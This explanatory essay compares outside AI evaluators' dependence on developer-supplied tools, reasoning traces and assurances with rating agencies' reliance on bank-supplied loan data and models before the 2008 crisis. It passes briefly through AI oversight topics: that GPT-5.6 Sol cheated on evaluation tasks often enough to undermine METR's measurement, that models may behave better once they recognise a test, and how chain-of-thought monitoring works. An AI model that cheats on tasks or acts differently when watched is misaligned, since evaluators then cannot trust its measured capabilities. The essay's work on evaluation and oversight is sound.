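# Risks of AI evaluators relying on developer-supplied tools and summaries

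## What do AI evaluators depend on developers for, and why compare them with rating agencies?

A third-party AI evaluator is an outside organisation that tests an AI developer's models or reviews its safety claims. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, sees such work as a way to confirm safety claims, add methodological independence and bring in expertise that a developer lacks. It is also useful to governments, customers and the public, who can seldom examine an advanced model in depth themselves. But the evaluator often works with software, documents and statements from the developer. Credit rating agencies were in a similar position before the financial crisis of 2007–08, when they graded complex securities using information from the banks that had assembled them.

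### What OpenAI supplied for one evaluation

METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do autonomously and what risks follow from that. On June 26, 2026, METR published a summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was about to release as its flagship model. For this work OpenAI provided:

- access to the model through an API (an interface through which outside programs send it requests), both in its final form and in a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safety restrictions;
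- access through the API to the model's raw chain of thought;
- a setup guide to the Codex harness, written for third-party assessors;
- updated answers to key claims from a questionnaire that belonged to METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report, an earlier risk assessment exercise.

METR's summary also mentions reports of incidents inside OpenAI and scores from other benchmarks as inputs. Each input on this list gives the evaluator something it could not easily get elsewhere, and each raises a different problem.

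The first dependency is the harness, also called a scaffold, which is the software around a language model. On its own, a model only turns text into more text. To repair a program or search a network, it needs a harness that gives it prompts and tools, stores its progress and lets it retry after an error. *Unlocking the Codex harness* (Chen, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as the loop and logic that run beneath every version of the product, from the web app to the command line. An assessor who follows the setup guide therefore runs the model inside software that the developer built.

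Evaluators have a good reason to rely on developers' tools and advice. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that a model may finish a long task in a harness that preserves its progress but never finish it in a simpler one. A low score can therefore reflect a poor setup and reveal little about the model. Drawing out a model's strongest performance is called elicitation, and the developer usually knows best how to do it. OpenAI accordingly gives evaluators guidance on elicitation and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex. This reliance is a problem because the developer also has a stake in the score.

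METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most of them it pays skilled people to do the work and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the human time. With t for the human time, such a curve can take the form

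p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number is a measure of difficulty. It is not the time for which a model can work unattended, and it does not mean that the model has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

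METR supplies most of what it needs to measure a time horizon, including the tasks, the human timings, the scoring and the final review, but the model has to come from the developer. The time horizon therefore depends less on developers than much of the other evidence in the field. Even so, METR relied partly on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated on tasks so often that METR distrusted its own measurement.

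A few people cannot check about a thousand long runs for cheating by reading them, so evaluators use model graders, which are AI models that score, flag or summarise the output of other models. METR flags suspicious runs manually and with language models and keyword searches, and several human reviewers then check the flagged runs. Developers use graders too. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model family, a model has five hours to improve a smaller model, and a judge model gives zero to any attempt it classifies as cheating.

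The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It often includes things the answer leaves out, such as a remark that a shortcut breaks the rules. The developer decides whether an evaluator sees the raw text or only a summary written by another model. According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute found that monitors reading GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning worked especially well when given the raw text. The institute had the full reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol but not for the two older models it used as baselines, which weakened the comparison.

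Evaluators also rely on developer assurances, such as answers to a questionnaire. These are statements by the developer about its model or training that the evaluator takes as premises. For example, METR counts it in OpenAI's favour that the company does not train against the chain of thought, meaning that it does not penalise the model for what it writes there. Such penalties could teach a model to hide its intentions. An outsider cannot find out from a model's responses alone how the company trained it, so someone inside has to provide the answer or open the records.

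An evaluator may depend on a developer for tools, documents (including assurances and incident reports), and AI-generated summaries or grades. But it first needs access to the model. METR lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks 12 of them as partnerships with developers. The three without company involvement all cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. Evaluators can also test a closed model after its release, as METR occasionally does, but testing it before release requires the developer's consent.

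### Generating facts and analysing evidence

"Third-party evaluation" covers two different jobs, which Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls fact generation and evidence analysis. Fact generation is running a test and reporting the result, while evidence analysis is assessing whether facts reported by others, often the developer, support the conclusion drawn from them. Shlegeris classes the dangerous-capability tests of METR and the UK institute as fact generation, and METR's review of a sabotage risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as evidence analysis. He finds it odd that widely cited papers on AI auditing don't distinguish between the two, since they plausibly require very different skills.

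METR's May 2026 review is an example of evidence analysis. In February, Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found the argument inadequate. It gave little weight to an internal survey about how staff used the model because of the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone. But by May there was other evidence, including METR's own evaluations of the model and the absence of public reports that it had automated any key field, so METR agreed that the risk was very low.

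METR could fault the argument and still reach a verdict because it had facts from outside the developer's case. A reviewer without such facts would have had to trust weak evidence or offer no verdict. METR was in a weaker position two months earlier, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, it doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because the model might have behaved better after recognising that it was in a test, and the tests had already missed some minor misbehaviour. METR has continued to review Anthropic's risk reports, publishing reviews of two sections of the August 2026 report in October and November.

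Shlegeris doubts that evaluators could escape the problem by generating more facts themselves. He suspects that, in the period when AI poses the most serious risks, third parties should generate only a fairly small share of the relevant facts and companies will report the rest. An analyst would then work several steps away from whoever made the original observation. If Shlegeris is right, evaluators will keep depending on developers, and the useful question is how well an analyst can detect when a reported fact is wrong or a relevant one is missing.

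The public sees less than the evaluator does. A developer may show an evaluator confidential material on the condition that the evaluator publishes only its conclusion. Shlegeris calls this "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as a criticism and expects to choose a milder term. He applies it when the conclusion depends on facts that the report does not state. If an evaluator reports that a model solved 40 of 50 problems, readers have to trust that the count is honest, but they can compare it with other counts and dispute what it implies. They can do neither if the evaluator writes only that, "based on private facts, things look ok".

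Either the evaluator or the developer may hold the confidential information. Shlegeris says that in capability testing it is the evaluator, presumably because evaluators keep test tasks private so that models cannot learn the answers in advance. In METR's sabotage review, the confidential information was Anthropic's. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's case in the February report on automated research also relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal test suites, monitoring for signs of faster research, and the staff survey. METR had seen some of this material through other collaborations and tried to mark where it had influenced the review, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

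In its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR both generated facts, by running its tasks, and analysed evidence, by weighing OpenAI's incident reports and benchmark scores. METR's summary does not list those scores, so by Shlegeris's test part of its conclusion rests on undisclosed facts. Confidentiality agreements, like the one under which OpenAI reviewed METR's text before publication, make this hard to avoid.

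### The rating agencies' position

A bank that lends money for houses can sell the loans and lend again. In the years before 2008, banks bought large numbers of mortgages, pooled them, and sold investors securities that paid out of the borrowers' repayments. The sellers divided these securities, a kind of structured product, into classes called tranches that differ in the order they bear losses.

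A pool of $100 million in mortgages might be split into three tranches: $5 million at the bottom, $15 million in the middle and $80 million at the top. If $4 million of the loans go bad and nothing is recovered, only the bottom tranche loses money. If losses reach $12 million, the bottom tranche is worthless and the middle one loses $7 million. Investors at the top lose nothing until losses pass $20 million. A pool of risky loans can therefore yield a large security that looks very safe, but its safety depends on correctly estimating how many loans will fail together.

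A credit rating is an agency's opinion, on a scale with AAA at the top, of how likely investors are to be paid. According to *Ratings in structured finance* (2008), by the Committee on the Global Financial System, a body of central bankers, the rating of a mortgage tranche is in effect a judgement on whether the economy will deteriorate so far that losses exceed the tranche's protection. In the example, a AAA rating for the top tranche means the agency considers losses above 20% extremely improbable. To judge this, an agency needs data on the loans and a model of how they would fare if house prices fell. The Committee says such ratings relied more heavily on quantitative models than ratings of ordinary companies did, and had a shorter record to draw on.

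The issuer sells the product and is often legally a trust or company that exists only for one deal. The arranger is the bank that designs the deal, chooses the loans and tranches, and deals with the rating agency. Under the issuer-pays arrangement, the issuer pays for the rating, and investors pay the agency nothing directly. Many investment mandates used ratings to define what a fund could buy. The Committee concluded that many investors had relied too heavily on ratings, perhaps without seeing how much risk lay in products built out of other structured products. In 2007 the agencies cut ratings by several grades at a time far more often for structured products than for corporate debt.

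In both AI evaluation and credit rating, the party being examined holds the information, and outsiders act on the checker's verdict because they cannot do the checking themselves. An AI developer has the model, the training records and the incident logs, much as the arranger of a rated deal had the loan files and the deal's design. Officials or customers may accept a model because of an evaluator's report, as investors bought because of a grade. Using material from the examined party, as evidence or as a tool, is reliance, and some reliance is unavoidable in either field. Reliance becomes capture when it lets the examined party determine the conclusion and the checker cannot detect or correct this.

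One difference is that rating agencies earned their fees from the issuers they rated, while METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations. Companies including OpenAI and Anthropic do give METR model access and the tokens (units of model use) that its tests consume. An evaluator that charges nothing can still lose access, so the absence of a fee makes the comparison weaker but not invalid.

Dependence on issuers was only one cause of the ratings' failures. The Committee also blames the agencies' own forecasts and the short history of the data behind their models. In January 2007 the agencies expected house prices across the United States to stay flat during the downturn; a year later they expected a fall of 20%. Honest and complete loan files would not have corrected the first forecast. The Committee's other main explanation is that the agencies underestimated the risk from the lenders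 who made the loans and were slow to notice that lending standards had deteriorated. This failure is closer to the problem in AI evaluation.

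## How did rating agencies come to rely on loan data they did not check?

To rate a mortgage security, an agency needed data on thousands of loans, which it got from the bank that wanted the rating. The bank had got the data from lenders, who relied on borrowers, brokers and appraisers. Each party could have checked the data it received. Some did, but they rarely passed on their findings, and the agencies did not verify the data themselves.

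### From the loan file to the rating

Suppose someone buys a $300,000 house with a $240,000 mortgage and a $45,000 second lien, which is a loan against the same house that gets repaid only after the mortgage if the house has to be sold. The buyer has put in $15,000, or 5% of the price, but seems to have put in 20% if the mortgage record leaves out the second lien. If house prices then fall 10%, the buyer owes $15,000 more than the house is worth but, according to the record, still has $30,000 of equity. People who owe more than their house is worth cannot clear their debts by selling it, so they are more likely to default.

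The lender assembled the loan file, which contained the application, any evidence of income, the house appraisal and the settlement papers. It was best placed to check these documents because it dealt with the borrower and could order a credit report. But a lender that sells its loans passes on much of the risk, and the appraisers who might have restrained it depended on lenders for business, as UT News' *Lending Fraud Could Wreck Economy Again* (2020) points out.

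Kruger and Maturana (2021) found in *Collateral misreporting in the residential mortgage-backed security market* that 45% of appraisals for house purchases exactly equalled the purchase price and almost none fell below it. On average, the appraisals were 5% higher than the estimates of automated valuation models. Some of this gap could arise without appraisers inflating values, because a low appraisal may end a sale and leave no loan to study, but that wouldn't explain why so many appraisals matched the price exactly.

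The arranger next bought the loans in bulk and received a "tape", an electronic file with the main facts about each loan. It could compare the tape with the paper files, and banks commonly hired a due diligence firm to do this for a sample of the loans.

The agency then received the loan data from the arranger and fed them into its rating model, which had errors of its own. It could have asked for a sample of the loan files or for the due diligence firm's report. In principle, it could also have compared the data with credit bureau records, where the buyer's second lien would probably have appeared. Investors came last and had the least information, only the rating and a prospectus written for the seller.

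### What Clayton found in the samples

Clayton Holdings reviewed loans for virtually every big Wall Street firm. Its former president, D. Keith Johnson, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010), which Congress had set up to investigate the crisis, that Clayton was the largest company of its kind in the United States and Europe. *Testimony of Vicki Beal* (Beal, 2010), by a senior vice president who appeared at the same hearing, gives the fullest account of Clayton's procedure.

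The bank chose the sample, generally 10% to 20% of the pool, and dictated the scope of the review. It might pick loans at random or pick the ones that worried it, and it generally did not tell Clayton which. Clayton's reviewers compared the tape with the file, checked that the loan complied with the law, and measured it against the lender's own guidelines and any tolerances the bank had set. They then gave it one of three main grades:

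- 1 if the loan met the guidelines;
- 2 if it fell short but had enough compensating strengths;
- 3 if it fell short and did not.

When a loan received a grade of 3, the seller could supply missing papers or argue for a better grade. The bank could also waive the problem, in which case Clayton recorded the loan as "2W".

Clayton did not confirm that the documents in a loan file were authentic. A forged payslip that matched the loan tape would pass, and a second lien might go unnoticed if it appeared in neither the file nor the tape.

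According to Clayton's figures for the Commission, as HuffPost reported them, Clayton initially flagged 28% of the loans, or 255,802, even in this limited check. It found that 54% of the loans met the standards and another 18% passed because of mitigating factors such as a large down payment. Clients waived the objections to 100,653 loans, which is 39% of those flagged and about 11% of all the loans Clayton examined.

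The loans outside the samples probably mattered more than the waivers, which attracted most of the attention. If a bank draws a random sample of 500 loans from a pool of 5,000, then at Clayton's average rates 140 loans fail and the bank waives 55 of them. Even if it refuses to buy the other 85, the 4,500 unexamined loans contain about 1,260 more failures. The review lowers the share of failing loans in the pool only from 28% to about 27%. To lower it further, the bank would have had to examine the rest of the pool whenever a sample was bad. Beal says that clients did negotiate larger samples "on occasion", but HuffPost reports that samples shrank to as little as 5% at the height of the boom.

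The 28% does not measure how many loans were bad. If banks often picked the loans that worried them for review, the rate for whole pools was lower. The failures also ranged from a missing appraisal to a credit score of 640 where the guidelines required 650. But a loan could also meet a lender's guidelines because they were lax, and Beal warns that a grade of 1 did not mean a loan was likely to perform. Clayton protested in October 2010 that analysts had misinterpreted its reports, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Clayton Defends Non-Agency MBS Due Diligence* (2010).

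Banks used the review results to, among other things, negotiate a lower price for the pool, which compensated them for buying worse loans. Investors could not ask for a similar discount because the banks did not tell them what the reviews had found. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in its final report that major institutions knew a significant percentage of the sampled loans fell short of the standards and sold the securities anyway.

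Clayton's reports belonged to its clients, and Beal knew of no case in which the agencies or investors had received them as part of a deal. Yet *Raters Ignored Proof of Unsafe Loans, Panel Is Told* (Morgenson, 2010) reported testimony from the same week that the agencies had dismissed conclusive evidence of dubious loans. Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, maintained that his company had studied conditions aggressively. Beal's account is compatible with the other testimony if the agencies had a chance to learn about the general pattern but did not get the reports on the deals they were rating.

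In Shlegeris's terms, Clayton generated facts and the agencies analysed evidence, but Clayton's findings did not reach the agencies. Clayton's clients chose which loans it reviewed and who saw the results. Its fees were not the problem, because it charged a standard amount per loan whatever grade it gave and so gained nothing directly from being lenient.

### What the SEC found inside the agencies

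In July 2008 the SEC (2008), the US securities regulator, published the findings of a ten-month examination of Fitch, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P). Its staff reviewed the three agencies' ratings since January 2004 of securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit), including products built out of other mortgage securities. They checked whether the agencies followed their own published methods and managed their conflicts of interest.

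According to the SEC staff's full report, no rule required the rating agencies to verify loan data or to find out whether anyone else had. Each agency had publicly disclosed that it did not verify the data, and each regarded due diligence as the job of other parties to the deal. On data checks, the SEC's announcement stated only that the agencies were "implementing new practices" for the information they received.

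Fitch later examined the files of 45 loans that should have carried a low risk of default. Its analysts saw what looked like fraud or misrepresentation in almost every file, as Risk.net reported in *Fraud and incompetence led to subprime crisis, Fitch says*. They found poor underwriting even more often than outright deception. A sample this small and selective cannot give a rate for the whole market, but it was enough for Fitch to see a problem. Fitch said it would examine loans more directly in future.

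Rating agencies were already in the habit of accepting what issuers supplied before the mortgage boom. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Senator Joseph Lieberman complained that the agencies had generally taken its officials' statements at face value, and that S&P's analysts had not read its proxy statement, a disclosure document for shareholders (quoted in Lupica, 2009, *Credit Rating Agencies, Structured Securities, and the Way Out of the Abyss*). An agency rating a listed company at least had published, audited accounts, whereas a loan tape came with nothing equivalent unless the agency asked for it.

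Growth made it harder for rating agencies to check loan data. The number and complexity of deals had risen substantially since 2002, and the SEC found that some agencies appeared to have struggled with the increase. According to Lupica, the agencies' business grew tenfold during the boom. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, said that when they "didn't have enough staff to do the job right, they often cut corners." Agencies that could barely keep up with the modelling were unlikely to choose to read loan files as well.

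None of the three agencies had comprehensive written procedures for rating these products. They did not always record why a rating departed from the model's result, how the rating committee had reached its decision, or who had taken part. Analysts can have good reasons to overrule a model, but without a record nobody can later tell a sound adjustment from a favour to the issuer. The problem persisted into the crisis. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a US Senate subcommittee staff report, found that neither Moody's nor S&P could produce meaningful records from the time explaining its mass downgrades of July 2007.

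The SEC also found that the agencies monitored existing ratings less rigorously than they assigned new ones. This made the lack of verification more harmful. An agency that doesn't check loan data can still discover its mistake when borrowers start to miss payments, but only if it monitors the loans and is willing to change the rating.

### How much of the data was wrong?

Economists later measured the errors by comparing sellers' disclosures with independent records. *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries* (Piskorski, Seru and Witkin, 2015) used credit bureau data to look for second liens that the disclosures had left out, as in the example of the $300,000 house. An earlier draft also looked for misreported occupancy, where an investment property is recorded as the borrower's home. This matters because people are usually quicker to abandon an investment than their home.

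Piskorski and colleagues found false information about the borrower's equity in 7% to 14% of loans. These loans defaulted at a 70% higher rate than similar loans, and every reputable intermediary had sold securities that contained misreported loans. The false figures probably entered late in the chain from borrower to investor, so someone nearer the borrower may well have had the correct ones.

Griffin and Maturana (2016), in *Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?*, looked for unreported second liens, misreported occupancy and overstated appraisals. About 48% of loans had at least one of these, and loans with misreporting were 51% more likely to become delinquent. The 48% figure is so much higher than that of Piskorski and colleagues partly because it includes overstated appraisals, which can be identified only by estimating what the house was worth. Second liens are a matter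 of record, so the lower figure is more reliable.

Griffin and Maturana also found that misreporting was about as common in loans with full documentation as in those with little, so an agency could not have protected itself by favouring well-documented loans. In two-thirds of the cases where a second lien went unreported, the same lender had made both loans and so almost certainly knew about the second one.

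Not every omission was necessarily meant to deceive investors. Yavas and Zhu, in *Misreporting of Second Liens in Portfolio Mortgages and Privately Securitized Mortgages*, also studied loans that banks had kept for themselves. Over 27% of those loans had second liens, compared with over 33% of the securitised ones, and the records missed more than 40% of the liens across both groups. A bank has no obvious motive to mislead itself, so some of the errors presumably came from borrowers or poor record-keeping. Whether an omission was deliberate made little practical difference to a rating agency, since comparing the data with outside records could have exposed it either way.

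How much damage did false data do to the ratings? A rough calculation helps. Let d be the default rate that a pool would have if all its data were true, m the share of misreported loans, and r the proportion by which their default rate exceeds that of similar loans. The pool's default rate is then

d × (1 + r × m)

Defaults rise by about 10% with the highest figures from Piskorski and colleagues (m = 0.14, r = 0.7). They rise by about 24% with those from Griffin and Maturana (m = 0.48, r = 0.51), using delinquency as a proxy for default.

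In the $100 million pool described earlier, the bottom tranche absorbs the first $5 million of losses and the middle tranche absorbs the next $15 million. If the agency expected losses of $10 million, false data would raise them to about $12.4 million, using the larger figure. The middle tranche would then lose $7.4 million instead of the expected $5 million, while the top tranche would still lose nothing. Misreporting on this scale could therefore ruin the rating of a middle tranche, and of any product built from such tranches, but it would not cause losses on a well-protected AAA security unless house prices also fell. These figures are averages, however, and Griffin and Maturana found that misreporting helps explain why some pools did much worse than others.

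The Atlanta Fed's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013) went further. Responding to the draft by Piskorski and colleagues, it argued that any deception had little or no effect on investors' decisions and so was unlikely to have played a significant part in the crisis. Kruger and Maturana found that borrowers with inflated appraisals paid higher interest rates, which suggests that lenders recognised the extra risk, but the prices of the securities hardly reflected it. Perhaps investors would not have cared about the appraisals, which would fit the Atlanta Fed's view, or perhaps they never had the information that lenders were using. Even if the Atlanta Fed's view is right, an agency that did not check the loan data could not know whether the errors in it were large or small.

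### An opinion with no duty to audit

The agencies argued in their defence that a rating is an opinion about credit risk and that they had never agreed to audit anyone's data. In a definition reproduced by Lupica, S&P calls an issuer rating a "current opinion" and says it is not a recommendation to buy, sell or hold. A senior S&P officer said that assigning a rating is "as much an art as it is a science".

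The agencies had some grounds for relying on unchecked loan data. They had disclosed that they did not verify it, and the banks that sold the securities were responsible for the prospectuses. UT News reports that many underwriters at these banks admitted, in settlements with the Department of Justice, to knowingly putting false figures in the prospectuses. Agencies that relied on those figures were deceived too. Auditing every file would also have meant repeating the lender's work on thousands of loans per deal.

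Investors and regulators gave ratings more weight than an ordinary opinion. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that many investors preferred highly rated securities, or faced regulations that encouraged them to buy such securities or barred them from buying others. Some also had to sell when a security lost its investment-grade rating, so the downgrades of 2007 set off forced sales. In June 2008 the SEC proposed changing how its own rules used ratings, to fit the aim that investors judge credit risk for themselves. This suggests that the rules had not always treated ratings as mere opinions. Moody's gave its top rating to $869 billion of mortgage securities in 2006, and 83% of them were later downgraded, according to the Commission's chairman, quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *Warren Buffett Testifies at FCIC Hearing* (2010).

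The Senate staff found that analysts at Moody's and S&P knew about lax lending standards and poor-quality loans in the years before the crisis, which the defence also leaves out. Even without a duty to audit, an analyst who doubts the data can require more protection beneath the top tranche or decline to rate the deal. The staff also noted that accurate ratings might have slowed the business that both agencies earned their fees from.

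Investors could not easily do the checking that the agencies disclaimed. An investor who took the disclaimer seriously could refuse to buy, but had few ways to find out whether the loan data were true.

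## How did issuers shape the models behind the ratings?

The rating agencies mostly ran their own models, though banks did write some of the models that rated their own products. Banks also influenced the results by supplying the inputs, by tailoring products to models that the agencies had made available, and in some cases by supplying assumptions about how markets would behave.

Much of the evidence concerns collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), structured products whose pools hold corporate loans, bonds or tranches of other structured products. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2009) studied 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one of the three big agencies, which they do not name. They put the agency's average figures for each pool into a simple textbook simulation and compared the results with those of the agency's own model.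 The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.82. The agency's model allowed a AAA rating for 63% of the average CDO, slightly more than the simulation's 58%. If banks had rewritten the model in their own favour, its results would probably have differed more from the simulation's.

### How a CDO qualified for AAA

The agency's model simulated thousands of possible futures for the pool to estimate how likely losses of each size were. The agency then found the loss that the pool had only a tiny chance of exceeding. For a AAA tranche lasting seven years, Fitch set that chance at 0.08%. If a pool had a 0.08% chance of losing more than 30%, up to 70% of the CDO could be rated AAA, with the other 30% absorbing losses first.

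The tranche also had to pass a cash-flow test, in which the arranger simulated the CDO's payments under different interest rates, recovery rates and timings of default. Four versions of each, for example, would give 64 scenarios. The arranger then reported the largest loss the tranche could withstand in the worst scenario, and the tranche qualified if that figure was above the agency's 30%.

So the arranger supplied half of the comparison as well as the data on the pool, including loan data that may have gone unverified. The pool was often incomplete at this stage, so the analyst worked partly from a projection of what it would contain. According to Griffin and Tang, the agency and the arranger might discuss the assumptions over several rounds. An arranger that still disagreed could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency.

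### Why small errors grow in the senior tranche

*The Economics of Structured Finance*, by Coval, Jurek and Stafford, describes pooling and tranching. An example with only two loans can show how these can go wrong.

Suppose a pool contains two loans of $1 million each, and a loan that defaults pays nothing. The junior tranche takes the first $1 million of losses and the senior tranche takes the second. The junior tranche therefore loses if either loan defaults, while the senior tranche loses only if both do.

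| Chance that each loan defaults | How the defaults are related | Chance that the junior tranche loses | Chance that the senior tranche loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Independent | 19% | 1% |
| 20% | Independent | 36% | 4% |
| 10% | Always together | 10% | 10% |

If the agency believes the default rate is 10% when it is really 20%, it underestimates the risk of the loans by a factor of two and the risk of the senior tranche by a factor of four. A mistake about correlation can be worse. The loans in the last row of the table are as risky as those in the first, and the expected loss on the whole pool is the same, but the senior tranche is ten times as risky because risk has moved up from the junior tranche.

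Most real cases lie between independence and perfect correlation. If each loan defaults with probability p and the correlation between the defaults is ρ, the chance that both default is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p at 10%, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the senior tranche's risk from 1% to 1.9%. An analyst with a few years of data from good times could easily mistake 0.1 for zero.

Building securities out of other securities makes this worse. Suppose an arranger combines the senior tranches of two such pools into a security that loses only if both tranches lose. If the loans default independently, its chance of loss is 0.01% when each loan has a 10% chance of default and 0.16% when each has a 20% chance, so doubling the loans' risk multiplies the security's risk by 16. If all four loans always default together, a 10% chance of default gives the security a 10% chance of loss, a thousand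 times the estimate that assumed independence.

### Designing products against a known model

The agencies gave away their rating software, which was called VECTOR at Fitch, CDO ROM at Moody's and CDO Evaluator at S&P. Griffin and Tang note that, as a result, the people who structured CDOs often knew the probable rating before they asked for one.

An arranger could use a rating agency's published modelling software to search for the pool and the tranche sizes that would only just pass, much as an AI developer can tune a system to a test setup it knows. There are still good reasons to publish a model. The Committee on the Global Financial System wanted the agencies to make theirs easier to use so that investors could see how a rating would respond to different assumptions.

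This kind of search is harmful even if the arranger is honest, because it selects for the model's mistakes. Suppose a model is too harsh on some pools and too lenient on others. If arrangers chose pools without consulting the model, the mistakes might roughly cancel out across the market. But an arranger who looks for the pool with the largest AAA tranche will tend to pick one on which the model is too lenient, even without knowing it.

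S&P's model for CDOs of corporate debt, for example, assumed no correlation between companies in different industries. In the two-loan example, an arranger could get the 1% figure by choosing borrowers from two industries, even if the true risk was 1.9%. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) quotes Wachovia analysts who in 2005 called the assumption outdated and implausible, and weren't surprised that S&P dominated the publicly rated part of this market. In December 2005, after updating its criteria, S&P put 35 tranches from 18 deals on a watch list. Fourteen of those deals were rated only by S&P.

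The models also affected what the market produced. Moody's gave CDOs credit for diversity, and Benmelech and Dlugosz cite an account in which that credit led managers to buy asset-backed securities from sectors they would otherwise have avoided. The Committee also suspects that some weakly capitalised lenders took advantage of the agencies' transparent criteria, enabling borrowers to misstate their income or whether they would live in the house.

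### The Rembrandt notes

An Australian court case documents in unusual detail how a bank supplied the assumptions too. The Dutch bank ABN AMRO invented the constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO) in about April 2006 and later sold versions in Australia under the name Rembrandt. In its summary of *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)* (2012), the Federal Court of Australia accepted a description of the product as "grotesquely complicated".

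In effect, investors in a CPDO sold insurance against default by the companies in two market indices. They earned premiums and paid out when a company defaulted. Every six months the CPDO closed its contract and opened another at the current premium. If premiums had risen, it lost money on the old contract but earned more on the new one. It could insure up to 15 times the money invested. After losses, it increased its exposure to win them back, a strategy ABN AMRO itself compared to doubling bets in a casino. If its value fell below 10% of the original investment, it closed and the investors lost nearly everything.

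To rate a CPDO, S&P simulated about 100,000 ten-year paths that the premiums might take. To earn a AAA rating, the CPDO had to default on fewer than 0.728% of them, or about 728 paths. The result depended heavily on a few inputs, including the starting premium, the long-term average to which premiums tended to return, and their volatility.

ABN AMRO had a good idea of how S&P would run this test, because S&P had rated other products for the bank and the bank had hired two former S&P employees. The bank worked out inputs that would produce a AAA rating and pressed S&P to adopt them. For the simulation, S&P adapted a model that ABN AMRO had developed for an earlier product. S&P still hadn't finished its own CPDO model when it rated the last of the Rembrandt notes.

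S&P did not simply accept the bank's inputs, as its figures for the first CPDO show:

| Input | ABN AMRO's proposal | S&P's earlier estimate | Actual average since the indices began | What S&P used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility | 25% | 35% | About 28% | 15% |
| Long-term premium, per year | 1.00% | 0.72% | Roughly 0.5% | 0.40% for one year, then 0.80% |

S&P used a lower volatility in its rating than ABN AMRO had proposed. The bank had told S&P in writing five times that the actual volatility had averaged 15%, which made its proposal of 25% look cautious. The true figure was 28% or 29%. S&P believed the bank and never calculated the volatility itself, although it could easily have done so. S&P's rating committee then objected to the long-term premium of 1.00%, which was about double the historical average, and decided to model something closer to actual conditions. It therefore lowered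 the premium and also replaced the proposed 25% volatility with 15%, which it wrongly believed was the actual average.

Justice Jagot, who heard the case, found that without the volatility error S&P could not have given the CPDO a AAA rating on any rational basis. She also criticised S&P's own choice to assume that the low premium of 0.40% would last one year. The CPDO passed on that assumption, but S&P knew it would fail if the premium lasted two years. The judge called the distinction arbitrary and irrational.

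S&P had better information by the time it rated the later notes. It rated Rembrandt 2006-2 AAA in September 2006 using month-old modelling that assumed a starting premium of 0.36%. The premium had since fallen to about 0.32%, at which the notes would have failed. ABN AMRO knew that the rating was sensitive to this number but did not mention the fall. In October, S&P realised that lower premiums were a problem and decided that 15% volatility was too low. It still rated Rembrandt 2006-3 AAA on October 31 without modelling it, reasoning that it was a copy of the previous notes. A senior analyst who had worked on the CPDO ratings wrote that they "had nothing to do with the model!"

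Local Government Financial Services, a company that took deposits from councils in New South Wales, bought A$45 million of these last notes and sold about A$16 million of them to 13 councils. The notes collapsed in October 2008, and the councils got back less than 10% of their money.

The court held that S&P had misled investors and been negligent. S&P's AAA rating implied that S&P had reasonable grounds for its opinion and had used reasonable care in forming it, and neither was true. At least in Australian law, this largely defeats the defence that a rating is only an opinion, because an opinion can imply a claim about how the person formed it. The court also found ABN AMRO liable for its own misleading conduct and for being knowingly involved in S&P's. It divided liability for the councils' losses equally between S&P, ABN AMRO and Local Government Financial Services.

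In June 2014 three appeal judges unanimously upheld the finding that S&P had breached a duty of care to investors, as Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014) reported. The main reason, according to UNSW Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal*, was that S&P knew potential investors would rely on its view when deciding whether to buy. Mondaq's *Full Federal Court upholds landmark judgment* reports that the judges dismissed all the appeals and allowed only a cross-appeal about how to divide the liability. A Federal Court of Australia note says the 2012 decision is believed to be the first judgment against a rating agency for misleading conduct and negligence.

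The Rembrandt notes were atypical structured products because the CPDO was new and S&P had no finished model of its own to compare with the bank's. Investors told the Committee that the agencies had overreached to win fees, particularly on CPDOs. Moody's also misrated CPDOs, because of a computer modelling error that the *Financial Times* uncovered. An agency could therefore misjudge the product even without a false volatility figure from the bank.

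### More AAA than the model allowed

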